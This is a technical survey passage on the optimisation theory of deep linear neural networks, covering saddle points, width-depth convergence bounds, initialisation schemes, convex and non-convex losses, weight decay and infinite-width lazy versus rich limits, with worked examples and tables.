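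Kawaguchi also found that every saddle has negative curvature when there are two weight matrices, but some saddles have none when there are three or more. Negative curvature means that in some direction the loss falls in proportion to the square of the distance. For example, if each layer has one weight and the target is 1, the loss for weights near zero is about ½ − ab with two layers and ½ − abc with three. Setting every weight to 0.01 instead of zero lowers the loss by 10⁻⁴ with two layers, but only by 10⁻⁶ with three. A proof for deep networks therefore cannot distinguish every saddle from a minimum by checking only the gradient and the curvature.

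Kawaguchi extends the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network is active at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over which paths are active reduces the loss to that of a linear network. In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are active, so the extension does not contradict Yun and colleagues' finding that bad local minima exist.

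Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, identified exactly which saddles lack negative curvature. At such a saddle, the network must compute the best fit of its rank, and it must be impossible to add another mode by changing only two layers. For example, suppose the target is again diag(3, 1) and the network has three 2 × 2 weight matrices. If each matrix is diag(∛3, 0), the network computes diag(3, 0), and adding the missing mode requires changing all three layers, so there is no negative curvature. If the middle matrix is diag(∛3, 1) instead, the network computes the same function, but small changes to the outer layers can add the missing mode, so there is negative curvature.

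In this example, saddles without negative curvature occur at losses of 5 and 0.5 but not at 4.5. When a network is trained from small starting weights, its loss plateaus at the same two values, although Achour and colleagues say that nobody had studied which kind of saddle the training path approaches.

Achour and colleagues tested how long each kind of saddle delays training. They trained five-layer linear networks on random data using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. They started each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10 per cent of the size of the saddle's weights. The networks quickly left saddles with negative curvature, but often spent many passes through the data near saddles without it. The absence of bad local minima therefore does not guarantee fast training, and Achour and colleagues could not rule out that gradient descent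 without noise sometimes stays permanently near a saddle without negative curvature.

### Exactly equal widths

Dominé and colleagues impose the equal-width condition for their exact solution, but neither the matrix Riccati equation nor its general solution requires it. The equation follows from whitened inputs and λ-balanced weights alone. Its general solution inverts only the d1 × d1 matrix M(t), which is invertible at every width because it is the identity plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

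Dominé and colleagues use equal widths to turn the general solution into explicit formulas for each layer. They diagonalise the matrix F and describe the starting weights by two matrices, B and C, which measure how much those weights overlap with the growing and decaying directions of F. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, B has d1 rows and 10 columns, so it can have an inverse only if d1 is 10. They use this inverse to write the solution in a numerically stable form, and they prove that the network reaches the global minimum if B is invertible.

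A specific formula depends on the equal-width condition, but the condition combines two restrictions with different consequences. Allowing a bottleneck would make one conclusion false, since the network could no longer learn every mode. Extra hidden units would not cause this problem. If the weights are exactly balanced, W2ᵀW2 and W1W1ᵀ both have rank at most the smaller of d0 and d2, so after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the surplus units have no incoming or outgoing weights. They never acquire any under gradient flow, so the network trains exactly as it would without them.

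For nonzero λ, the balance condition limits the hidden layer's width. If λ is positive, W2ᵀW2 = λI + W1W1ᵀ has full rank d1, which is possible only if the hidden layer is no wider than the output. If λ is negative, the hidden layer can be no wider than the input. A network with 10 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10 outputs can therefore be λ-balanced only if λ = 0.

Dominé and colleagues also state that Fukumizu's 1998 solution allowed a bottleneck, whereas the account by Braun and colleagues rules one out. The general solution supports Dominé and colleagues' account, because it still holds when d1 is small.

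### Random weights at width one

The random-start condition concerns how long training takes. In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Shamir (2018) studied networks with a single weight in each layer. The gradient for one weight is then the error times the product of all the other weights. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that keeps the typical size of the signal constant from layer to layer, each weight has mean zero and variance one. But the average absolute value of such a Gaussian weight is only about 0.8, and the product of many of them is usually tiny. At depth 50, the product of the other 49 weights is typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

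Shamir proves that getting within a fixed distance of the lowest loss takes at least exp(cL) steps, for some positive constant c. This holds with probability approaching one exponentially fast as the depth L grows, and for learning rates up to a limit that grows exponentially with L. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient remains tiny throughout a region around the starting point, so that training cannot soon reach a steeper place. For squared loss with a negative target, and under mild conditions on the starting point, exp(L) steps are enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent, which nearly matches the lower bound.

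Starting all the weights near 1 avoids a tiny initial product, but this helps only if the target is positive. If the target is −1, the weights first shrink together until their product almost vanishes, and it then takes exponentially long for one of them to change sign.

To test whether using matrices avoids this problem, Shamir trained networks of 25 × 25 matrices towards the target −I, with depths from 2 to 8 and a limit of one billion steps. With Xavier initialisation, the training time still appeared to grow exponentially with depth, so 25 hidden units per layer were not enough to avoid the problem for this target with 25 outputs.

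### How width must grow with depth

Wider layers help because the random fluctuations in each layer average out. The table shows how 100 square layers of Gaussian weights with variance one over the width change a vector of length 1. The typical length is the geometric mean.

| Width | Typical length after 100 layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

The logarithm of the signal's length falls by roughly L/(2m), where L is the depth and m is the hidden width, so the width has to grow in proportion to the depth to keep the signal from vanishing.

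Du and Hu turned this into a convergence theorem in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. Leaving out logarithmic terms, it requires

m ≥ C·L·r·κ³·dL·(1 + ‖W*‖²).

Here C is an unspecified constant, r is now the rank of the input data, dL is the number of outputs, and W* is the best-fitting linear map, whose largest singular value is ‖W*‖. The number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σxx, so it is 1 for white inputs. With a learning rate proportional to 1/L, gradient descent from Gaussian weights then comes within ε of the lowest loss in a number of steps proportional to κ ln(1/ε). A single-layer model needs the same number of steps, up to a constant factor.

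The proof follows the network's predictions on the training data. Each step multiplies the vector of errors by approximately I − ηP, where P is a sum of one term per layer, each built from the layers before and after it. If every partial product of layers roughly preserves length, the eigenvalues of P stay away from zero and the errors shrink exponentially. Du and Hu show that wide Gaussian layers have this property at the start and keep it throughout training.

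Achour and colleagues connect this proof to the saddles. The product of all the layers after the first keeps full rank at every step, so any saddle on the path must have negative curvature. Training from these weights therefore never reaches the saddles without negative curvature that caused the long plateaus.

Hu and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian weights, width must grow almost in proportion to the depth L to avoid exponentially slow training. If all widths, including the input and output, are at most of order L^(1−γ) for some γ between 0 and 1, and a linear map fits the data perfectly, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between 80 and 120 per cent of the loss of an all-zero network for a number of steps that grows exponentially with L^γ. The product of the weight matrices over any stretch of at least a tenth of the layers is exponentially small, so the gradients are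 too small to move the weights out of that region any sooner. Shamir's result covers the extreme case, where the width is one.

### Orthogonal starting weights

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a product of 100 of them does too. Hu and colleagues use random orthogonal matrices, scaled by a constant, as starting weights and obtain the condition

m ≥ C·r̃·κ²·(dL(1 + ‖W*‖²) + ln(r/δ)),

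together with a hidden layer at least as wide as the input. The stable rank r̃ is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σxx divided by the largest one, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The depth L no longer appears.

Hu and colleagues show that no layer moves further than a distance R during training, where R is proportional to 1/L. Across all L layers, the relative change in a product is at most (1 + R/√m)^L − 1. In a deeper network, more layers change but each changes less, and the two effects cancel.

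The experiments used networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700, trained on 16 random samples with 1,024 inputs and 10 outputs. The boundary between networks that trained successfully and those that did not was a straight line in width and depth for Gaussian weights, but lay at nearly the same width at every depth for orthogonal weights.

Orthogonal initialisation does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum at width one, where every orthogonal weight is 1 or −1. Half of all initialisations give the product of the weights the wrong sign, and gradient descent with small steps then leads to the saddle at zero, as Shamir notes.

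### Later improvements

In *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, Zou, Long and Gu (2020) remove the required width's dependence on depth in another way. They give the hidden layers residual connections, start the hidden weights at zero, and keep the first and last layers fixed at random Gaussian values. Every hidden layer therefore starts as the identity, which also preserves length. Their theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from part of the data, but it requires wider layers in that case.

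The next table compares the main factors in the three bounds for data of rank 10 with 10 outputs. It leaves out the constants, the logarithms and the factor 1 + ‖W*‖², so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

| | L = 10, κ = 1 | L = 100, κ = 1 | L = 10, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Hu, Gaussian weights | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, orthogonal weights | 100 | 100 | at most 10,000 |
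| Zou and colleagues, residual connections | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

None of these theorems assumes white inputs, but they require wider layers as the inputs depart from whiteness. In the Gaussian bound, a κ of 10 increases the required width far more than a tenfold increase in depth does. Zou and colleagues reduce the required width to d0 + dL by choosing the first and last layers in a specific, non-random way. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and 10 classes, that width would be 794. But copying the inputs into the hidden layer and reading the outputs from its first units can fail.

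For two weight matrices, Zhang and Peyré replace these bounds with a condition on the starting weights. They define the network's output as an average over d1 hidden units. Random starting weights of variance σ² then add σ⁴d0d2/(2d1) to the expected starting loss, an amount that shrinks as the hidden layer widens. In one of their examples, the condition holds for the average over infinitely many units but can fail for a small random sample of them.

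*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to deep networks with wide Gaussian layers. The reconstruction error falls exponentially to a threshold. The number of steps grows only logarithmically with width but depends strongly on the accuracy required. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves bounds whose order depends on depth and an effective dimension rather than on the largest hidden width. A bottleneck can determine this effective dimension.

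In the proofs of Du and Hu and of Hu and colleagues, the partial products of layers stay close to their starting values, so training is lazy when the layers are wide enough. The theorems guarantee that wide networks reach the best fit, but they do not cover the small starting weights that produce the staircase.

### Autoencoders, adapters and language models

An autoencoder that compresses 784 pixels into 32 hidden units has a bottleneck by design, so it violates both the no-bottleneck and the equal-width conditions. It is also too narrow for the convergence theorems of Du and Hu and of Hu and colleagues. The landscape results still apply to its linear version. Baldi and Hornik show that the best linear autoencoder projects each input onto the leading principal components of the data, and that its squared error on a new input is the squared distance from that input to the space those components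 span. The hidden units need not match individual components, because the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units.

Whitening the inputs would make this autoencoder pointless. All of its modes would have strength 1, so no set of 32 directions would be better than any other.

Low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune large models, are also bottlenecks. They leave a large weight matrix fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it. Dominé and colleagues mention them as a practical use of two-layer linear networks. An adapter with 8 hidden units that modifies a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is 512 times too narrow for the equal-width condition. If the ideal change to the matrix has more than 8 substantial modes, the adapter cannot represent them all.

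The same adapter nearly meets the λ-balance condition. Adapters usually start with the second matrix at zero and the first one random. If the random entries are Gaussian with variance σ², W1W1ᵀ is an 8 × 8 matrix whose eigenvalues all lie within about 9 per cent of 4,096σ², so the weights are nearly λ-balanced with a negative λ. An exact solution for adapters would therefore depend more on extending the formulas to bottlenecks than on changing the starting weights.

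Whether a language model has a bottleneck depends on which part of it one treats as a linear network. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces and represents each by 768 numbers. A linear model that predicts each word piece from the previous one would have 50,257 inputs and outputs but a hidden width of 768, about 65 times too narrow for the no-bottleneck condition. It would also violate the other two conditions. Language models train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss, so the theorems of Baldi and Hornik and of Kawaguchi do not cover even this linear version.

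Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 expands 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units and then returns to 768. A linear version of this block has no bottleneck. It breaks the equal-width condition because its hidden layer is four times as wide as its input and output, but that layer is still far too narrow for the published convergence bounds. Those bounds include the product of rank and output dimension, which is about 590,000 even for white inputs of full rank.

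Networks of this shape train well in practice, so the bounds require much more width than seems necessary for training. The negative result of Hu and colleagues applies only when the widths are well below the depth, and the smallest version of GPT-2 has just 12 such blocks.

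## Squared loss and other convex losses

A loss can be convex in the network's output or in its weights. The squared loss ½(y − f)² is convex in the output f because its graph curves upwards everywhere. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is also convex in the output. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yf)).

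In a single-layer model the output is linear in the weights, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the weights. Adding a second layer removes the convexity in the weights. For example, if each layer has one weight and the only sample has x = 1 and y = 1, the logistic loss is 0.018 at the weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2), but 0.69 at their midpoint, (0, 0). Cohen and Razin use the zero gradient at the origin to show non-convexity for squared loss, and their argument applies to every differentiable loss that the zero map does not minimise.

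### Every local minimum is global

A deep linear network's loss is generally non-convex in its weights, even when it is convex in the output. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, prove that every local minimum is still global if the loss is convex and differentiable in the output and the network has no bottleneck. Unlike Kawaguchi's theorem for squared loss, theirs places no conditions on the data.

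The proof is short for two weight matrices. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end matrix W2W1. At a local minimum the gradients for both layers vanish, which means that

GW1ᵀ = 0 and W2ᵀG = 0.

We want to show that G itself is zero. Assume the output is at least as wide as the input (transposing all the matrices covers the opposite case). If W1 sends no nonzero input to zero, the first equation already implies G = 0.

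Otherwise W1 has rank below d0. Because there is no bottleneck, the hidden layer has at least d0 units, so some direction u in it satisfies uᵀW1 = 0. Adding δwuᵀ to W2, for any output vector w and small nonzero δ, changes neither the end-to-end matrix nor the loss. The new point has the same loss as a nearby local minimum, so it is also a local minimum, and (W2 + δwuᵀ)ᵀG = 0. Subtracting W2ᵀG = 0 leaves wᵀG = 0 for every w, so G = 0. For deeper networks, Laurent and von Brecht repeat this step layer by layer.

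The argument uses convexity only in its last line, to show that G = 0 implies a global minimum. If the loss is not convex, adding a second layer can turn a saddle into a local minimum. Laurent and von Brecht's example has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, and its loss is p² − q², where p and q are the two entries of the end-to-end matrix. This loss has a saddle at the origin and no lower bound. But if W1 = 0 and W2 = (1, 0), small changes to the weights can only produce end-to-end matrices in which q is much smaller than p, so the loss cannot fall.

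Differentiability matters because the subtraction assumes the same G in both equations, and at a kink the loss has no single gradient. With the convex loss |p| + max(1 − q, 0) − 1, the same weights give a local minimum with loss 0, although the lowest possible loss is −1. Absolute error also has a kink, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Bottlenecks under other losses

With a bottleneck, the hidden layer may have no unused direction u, so the proof fails. Squared loss still has no bad local minima in this case, but Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) show in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* that this is specific to squared loss.

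"Pure and Spurious Critical Points" separates the loss into two steps, from the weights to the end-to-end matrix and from that matrix to a number. It proves that, for a smooth convex loss, the network has bad local minima (local minima that are not global) exactly when the second step has them on the set of matrices the network can compute. Without a bottleneck, meaning a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output, this set contains all matrices of the right shape, and a convex function on it has no bad local minima. A bottleneck restricts the set to matrices of limited rank. The restricted set is not convex, since the average of two rank-one matrices can have rank two, and a convex function on a non-convex set can have bad local minima.

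To explain why squared loss escapes, Trager and colleagues compare an ellipse with a circle. The distance from a point near the centre of an ellipse to the curve has two local minima, one on each side, whereas from a distant point it has only one. For a circle it has one from anywhere except the exact centre. On whitened inputs, squared loss is the ordinary distance to the target matrix, and the matrices of limited rank behave like the circle. Stretching the space of matrices usually destroys this symmetry. (Non-white inputs stretch it too, but in a way that preserves rank and does no harm.)

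The target diag(3, 1) with one hidden unit gives a small example. Under squared loss, the end-to-end matrix diag(0, 1) is a saddle. Now count errors in the two off-diagonal entries four times. The loss is still convex in the end-to-end matrix W, and diag(3, 0) is still the best fit, with a loss of 0.5. But if each layer has length one and both rotate from the second axis towards the first by an angle θ, the loss is now

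4.5 + sin²θ − 3sin⁴θ,

which rises at first. The matrix diag(0, 1) has become a bad local minimum, and the same happens for any weighting above three. Such a loss can arise from ordinary squared errors if some samples lack some of their outputs, since each output then has its own input covariance.

### Errors that are not linear in the output

Squared loss matters even more for the path of training. The error, y − f, is linear in the output, so Σxx and Σyx summarise the data. Under logistic loss the corresponding term is y/(1 + e^(yf)), which is close to zero for samples the network already classifies correctly and confidently, and close to y for those it gets badly wrong.

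Two data sets with scalar inputs show the difference. In the first, the product yx is 1 for half of the samples and 3 for the other half. In the second, it is −1 for a tenth of the samples and 7/3 for the rest. Both have Σyx = 2 and Σxx = 5, so under squared loss a linear network trains identically on both, and its best end-to-end weight is 0.4. Under logistic loss, the best weight for the second data set is about 1.38. The first has no best weight, because increasing the weight always lowers the loss.

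One part of the dynamics does not depend on the loss. For two balanced layers with end-to-end matrix W, Cohen and Razin's general equation becomes

τ dW/dt = −(WWᵀ)^½G − G(WᵀW)^½.

The loss affects only G, so the two square roots speed up movement along directions in which W is already large for any loss. Arora and colleagues add that a version of their convergence theorem holds for any differentiable convex loss if the layers are exactly balanced and the steps are infinitely small.

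### Logistic loss on separable data

A data set is linearly separable if some linear map gives every sample an output with the correct sign. Each doubling of that map lowers the logistic loss of every sample, so with repeated doubling the total loss approaches zero but never reaches it. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the same holds for every strictly decreasing loss of this kind. There are no local minima in this case, so Laurent and von Brecht's theorem remains true but cannot be used to determine where training ends.

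For networks with one output, Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, assume gradient flow from a point with a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than that of the zero map. They prove that the loss tends to zero and the weights in every layer grow without limit. Each layer, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix whose output direction aligns with the input direction of the next layer.

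This alignment follows from the conserved balance. The last layer is a single row, so it has rank one. The matrix W(j+1)ᵀW(j+1) − WjWjᵀ keeps its starting value while both terms grow, so it becomes negligible relative to them, and each layer takes on the rank and direction of the next. Under squared loss the weights stop growing, so a large initial imbalance never becomes negligible.

For the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky also show that the end-to-end vector converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the closest sample as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The proof requires the samples closest to the boundary to span the input space, and holds for almost all such data. A single-layer model converges to the same direction, so depth does not change the final classifier.

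The condition on the initial loss excludes starting points that lead to the saddle at zero, such as a = 1 and b = −1 when the target product is positive. For gradient descent, the theorem also requires step sizes that shrink as the weights grow, and it gives no rate of convergence.

The two-layer network with one weight per layer shows how slow this can be. Suppose again that x = 1 and y = 1, and that a = b at the start. The product u = ab obeys

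squared loss: du/dt = 2u(1 − u)/τ

logistic loss: du/dt = 2u/((1 + e^u)τ).

The table follows both from u = 10⁻⁶.

| Time | ab under squared loss | ab under logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7τ | 0.55 | 0.001 |
| 10τ | 0.998 | 0.022 |
| 15τ | 1.000 | 1.3 |
| 100τ | 1.000 | 6.9 |
| 1,000τ | 1.000 | 9.7 |

Both curves begin with a long plateau and exponential growth. Growth under logistic loss is half as fast at first, because an output of zero already gives the correct class a probability of ½. Later, the product levels off under squared loss, while under logistic loss a tenfold increase in training time adds only about 3 to it. Alignment is just as slow. If a² and b² started 10 apart, they would still be about 16 and 6 after 1,000τ.

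With more than two classes, cross-entropy also couples the modes. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, study a two-layer linear network with one input unit per sample. Under squared loss, each mode in this network grows independently along an S-shaped curve, but under cross-entropy, weights that start aligned generally do not stay aligned. Garrod and colleagues found an exception when the number of classes is a power of two and the modes come from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. The directions of the modes then stay fixed, but the growth of each mode still depends on the size of all the others, and there is no closed-form solution.

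The modes follow separate S-shaped curves only while they are small. Garrod and colleagues prove that all the modes eventually approach the same relative size, but with eight or more classes they can first move further apart. Training can also stay near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time, because it slows exponentially as the outputs grow. Starting from small random weights usually avoids both problems.

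### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. The loss remains convex in the output, but the total objective no longer depends only on the end-to-end matrix. Laurent and von Brecht's proof therefore fails, because adding δwuᵀ to W2 changes the penalty without changing the prediction.

This example again uses one weight per layer, with a target of 1 and a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Near zero, the objective for two layers is about ½ − ab + γ(a² + b²)/2. If γ is below 1, it falls when a and b grow together, so zero is a saddle. For three layers, the objective is about ½ − abc + γ(a² + b² + c²)/2. Close enough to zero, the penalty outweighs abc for any positive γ, so zero is a local minimum.

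| Strength of weight decay | Zero with two layers | Zero with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| γ below 0.40 | saddle | bad local minimum |
| γ between 0.40 and 1 | saddle | global minimum |
| γ above 1 | global minimum | global minimum |

*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) covers squared loss with weight decay, for networks with one output, any widths and inputs that need not be white. It proves that with two weight matrices and equal weight decay γ on both, zero is the global minimum if the length of Σyx is at most γ, and a saddle otherwise. With three or more matrices, zero is always a local minimum. The paper also gives the global minimum in closed form, apart from one number that is found by solving a polynomial equation. For two layers without noise in the hidden units, the end-to-end vector at the global minimum is Σyx(Σxx + cI)⁻¹ for some positive c.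 This is the solution of ridge regression, the standard single-layer method that penalises large weights.

The bad minimum at zero can trap networks that start with the small weights needed for the staircase. If a three-layer network has equal weights whose product starts at 10⁻⁶, each weight is 0.01. For a target of 1, any γ above 0.01 then pulls all three weights to zero, although a better minimum exists as long as γ is below 0.40. With two layers, the mode grows from any positive start as long as γ is below the mode's strength. Ziyin and colleagues found that tanh and ReLU networks with two hidden layers and standard starting weights also got stuck at zero when inputs and outputs were weakly correlated.

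*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies every critical point for networks with several outputs, trained with weight decay on the squared distance to a target matrix. Bad local minima can occur only with three or more layers, and at those depths every saddle has negative curvature except at special values of the weight decay. Weight decay therefore removes the flat saddles that delayed training in the experiments of Achour and colleagues, but it can introduce bad local minima.

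Weight decay also balances the layers. Under gradient flow, it makes the difference W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ shrink as e^(−2γt/τ). Without weight decay, the difference stays constant, so the layers are exactly balanced only if they start that way. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) shows that, with weight decay, every global minimum has balanced layers and an end-to-end matrix aligned with the target. For almost every target, all the global minima compute the same map.

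### Objectives used in practice

Convexity in the output is one of the more realistic assumptions in the theory. Image classifiers, and language models during pretraining, usually train on cross-entropy, which is convex in the output. A linear classifier for ten classes meets all of Laurent and von Brecht's conditions if each hidden layer has at least ten units. Their theorem does not cover a linear model with GPT-2's vocabulary and hidden width, because that model has a bottleneck.

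Theorists often use squared loss for convenience, although it is a less realistic choice for classification. *The Accuracy Well* (2026), a study of how classification accuracy changes during training, uses it because it is easier to analyse, but acknowledges that cross-entropy is more common.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a network to earn rewards, the objective is generally not convex even in the network's output. Suppose a network chooses between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Maximising the expected reward means minimising −1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is convex for positive f but concave for negative f. Adversarial training, in which networks have opposing objectives, does not minimise a single function. For a differentiable objective that is not convex, Laurent and von Brecht's argument still shows that G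 = 0 at every local minimum of a network without a bottleneck, but such a point can be a saddle of the single-layer problem, as in the example p² − q².

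## Infinitely many hidden units

The exact solutions do not cover independent Gaussian starting weights, but in infinitely wide layers the randomness of such weights averages out. Sums over the units grow with the width, so the weights or the output must be scaled down. Whether training is lazy or rich depends on how they are scaled.

### Two ways to scale the output

Nam and colleagues study this choice in a network with one input, one output and m parallel hidden units. It computes

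f(x) = (x/Z)(a1b1 + a2b2 + … + ambm)

and has to learn the target Sx. The constant Z depends on the width, and the usual choices are √m and m. Suppose that every a and b starts at 1 or −1, that half of the products ab are 1 and half are −1, and that x² averages 1.

Under gradient flow, a² − b² stays at zero in every unit. If S is positive, the weights in units with a positive product all grow by the same factor, and the weights in the other units shrink by that factor. Once the growing weights have reached the size e^r, the end-to-end weight is

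w = (m/2Z)(e^(2r) − e^(−2r)).

Setting w = S gives the size of the weights at the end of training. For S = 1, the growing weights end at the following values.

| Hidden units | Z = √m | Z = m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| 10,000 | 1.005 | 1.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0005 | 1.55 |

With Z = √m, each weight moves by only about 1/(2√m), because so many units contribute to the change in the output. With Z = m, the weights change by the same amount at any width. The equations for w show the same contrast:

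Z = √m: τ dw/dt = 2√(1 + w²/m)·(S − w)

Z = m: τ dw/dt = 2√(1 + w²)·(S − w).

As m grows, the square root in the first equation tends to 1 and the equation becomes linear. The second equation is for a learning rate m times larger, which makes up for the smaller gradients. It does not contain m, so it stays nonlinear at infinite width.

For general starting weights, Nam and colleagues find that the outcome depends on the ratio of the initial sum of all (a² + b²)/2Z to the target S. In this example, the sum is √m under the first scaling and 1 under the second. Large starting weights or a small target also make training lazy by raising this ratio.

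### The tangent kernel of a linear network

The 1/√width scaling makes deeper linear networks lazy as well, and their neural tangent kernel is simple enough to calculate by hand. Take a network with one output and L weight matrices whose entries start as independent Gaussian numbers of variance one. Each layer divides its result by the square root of its number of inputs, so the signal leaving layer j is hj = Wjh(j−1)/√d(j−1), with h0 = x. Let gj be the gradient of the output with respect to hj. The gradient for the weights of layer j is then

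gj h(j−1)(x)ᵀ/√d(j−1).

In a linear network, gj does not depend on the input. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs x and x′ is therefore

‖gj‖² · h(j−1)(x)ᵀh(j−1)(x′)/d(j−1).

As the hidden layers widen, the first factor tends to 1. The second tends to xᵀx′/d0, because a wide random layer preserves the average product of two signals. Every layer contributes the same amount, so the kernel is

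L·xᵀx′/d0.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, obtain this kernel as the first term of an expansion. In the lazy scaling, the change in the kernel during training is proportional to the depth divided by the width, so at infinite width the kernel stays fixed. The end-to-end matrix W then obeys

τ dW/dt = (L/d0)(Σyx − WΣxx).

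This is linear regression with a learning rate L/d0 times as large. On white inputs, the error in every mode shrinks as e^(−Lt/(d0τ)), regardless of the mode's strength.

The lazy limit thus removes the plateaus and the ordered learning of modes, which are why theorists study deep linear networks. Depth then changes only the speed of training. If the inputs are not white, the principal-component bias remains, but a single-layer model has it too. Theorems about this limit can be correct and useful, but for a linear network they are theorems about linear regression.

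### The law of the weights in a rich limit

With more than two weight matrices, dividing the output by the width is one part of the maximal update parametrisation (µP), which Yang and Hu introduced. *Infinite-Width Limit of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) compares µP with two alternatives for a network with three weight matrices, one output and hidden layers of width m. The three schemes differ in the variance of the starting weights.

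| Scheme | First matrix | Middle matrix | Last matrix | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent | 1 | 1/m | 1/m | lazy |
| µP | 1 | 1/m | 1/m² | rich |
| Integrable | 1 | 1/m² | 1/m² | degenerate |

In the integrable scheme, the signal passing through the middle matrix vanishes as m grows. Giving the middle weights a nonzero mean or changing the learning rate over time can fix this.

The µP limit is harder to analyse than the lazy one because the random middle matrix appears repeatedly in the training equations. Chizat and colleagues track how this matrix acts on random vectors. Multiplying a Gaussian vector by a very large random matrix gives a new Gaussian vector that is independent of the first. Multiplying the new vector by the transposed matrix gives the original plus another independent vector. The first and last layers, and the changes in the middle layer, are therefore combinations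 of independent Gaussian vectors, and training only alters the coefficients.

The coefficients are deterministic. They follow gradient descent on an infinitely wide linear network with fixed starting weights, most of which are zero. After k steps, only the first d0k rows of its outer layers can differ from zero, so 20 steps with 10 inputs require 200 rows. The coefficients determine the distribution of the weights at any step. The last layer's weights, multiplied by m, are Gaussian, and their variance is the sum of the squared coefficients. If the last layer starts with uniformly distributed weights instead, the later distribution is no longer Gaussian, but one can still calculate it.

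This theorem requires neither white inputs nor balanced weights. It covers mini-batches and any loss whose second derivative with respect to the output is bounded, which includes the logistic loss. But it assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows.

In a very wide network, individual weights in the middle matrix barely move even though training is rich. At width 10,000, they start at a typical size of 0.01 and change by about 0.0001. These small changes matter because they line up, so their effects add together. A 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with every entry equal to 0.0001 leaves a vector of ones unchanged, while the random starting matrix, with entries a hundred times larger, at most roughly doubles the length of any vector. Checking how far individual weights have moved therefore cannot show whether a network is lazy.

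For squared loss and gradient flow, Chizat and colleagues also prove that the infinitely wide network converges exponentially to the smallest end-to-end vector that achieves the lowest loss. They do not consider this very impressive in itself, since a single layer that starts from zero ends at the same vector, though by a different path. They use it to show that their description of the limit is precise enough to prove such results.

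A finite network stays close to the limit if it is wide enough. After a given number of steps, the expected squared distance between its end-to-end vector and the limit's falls almost as fast as 1/m, where m is the width, so a network of width 10,000 is typically about ten times closer than one of width 100. The experiments in *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* used 10 Gaussian inputs and 50 random starts, and the distance shrank at this rate both before training and after 1,000 steps.

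### From lazy to rich at infinite width

A rich limit does not always have a plateau. Chizat and colleagues multiplied the output of their infinite network by a constant, which is equivalent to changing the size of the starting weights. A small constant produced a plateau, and a large one brought the path close to that of linear regression.

Bordelon and Pehlevan build their theory around a similar constant, γ0. They divide the network's output by γ0m and adjust the learning rate so that γ0 does not affect how fast the loss initially falls. As γ0 tends to 0, the network becomes lazy, and γ0 = 1 corresponds to µP.

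Their method, dynamical mean field theory, comes from physics. In an infinitely wide layer, every unit behaves like an independent draw from a single distribution. This distribution depends on the inner products of the hidden signals, and of the gradients, for all pairs of samples and times. These inner products are themselves averages over the distribution, so one guesses them, calculates the resulting distribution, uses it to calculate new inner products, and repeats until they stop changing. For a linear network, the averages have explicit formulas, which leaves matrix equations that hold for any training data.

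For two weight matrices and perpendicular training inputs of equal length, everything reduces to one equation. If f is how much of the target the network has fitted and s is the target's size, then in suitable units of time

τ df/dt = 2√(1 + γ0²f²)·(s − f).

At γ0 = 1, this is the equation for the parallel units with Z = m. Apart from the unit of time, it is also the equation for aligned λ-balanced weights with λ = 2/γ0, so a large γ0 has the same effect as nearly balanced layers. The table shows f over time, starting from zero, for s = 1.

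| γ0 | Time to reach half | Share of the time to 90 per cent that f spends below 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35τ | 5% |
| 1 | 0.33τ | 5% |
| 10 | 0.15τ | 18% |
| 100 | 0.026τ | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.0038τ | 55% |

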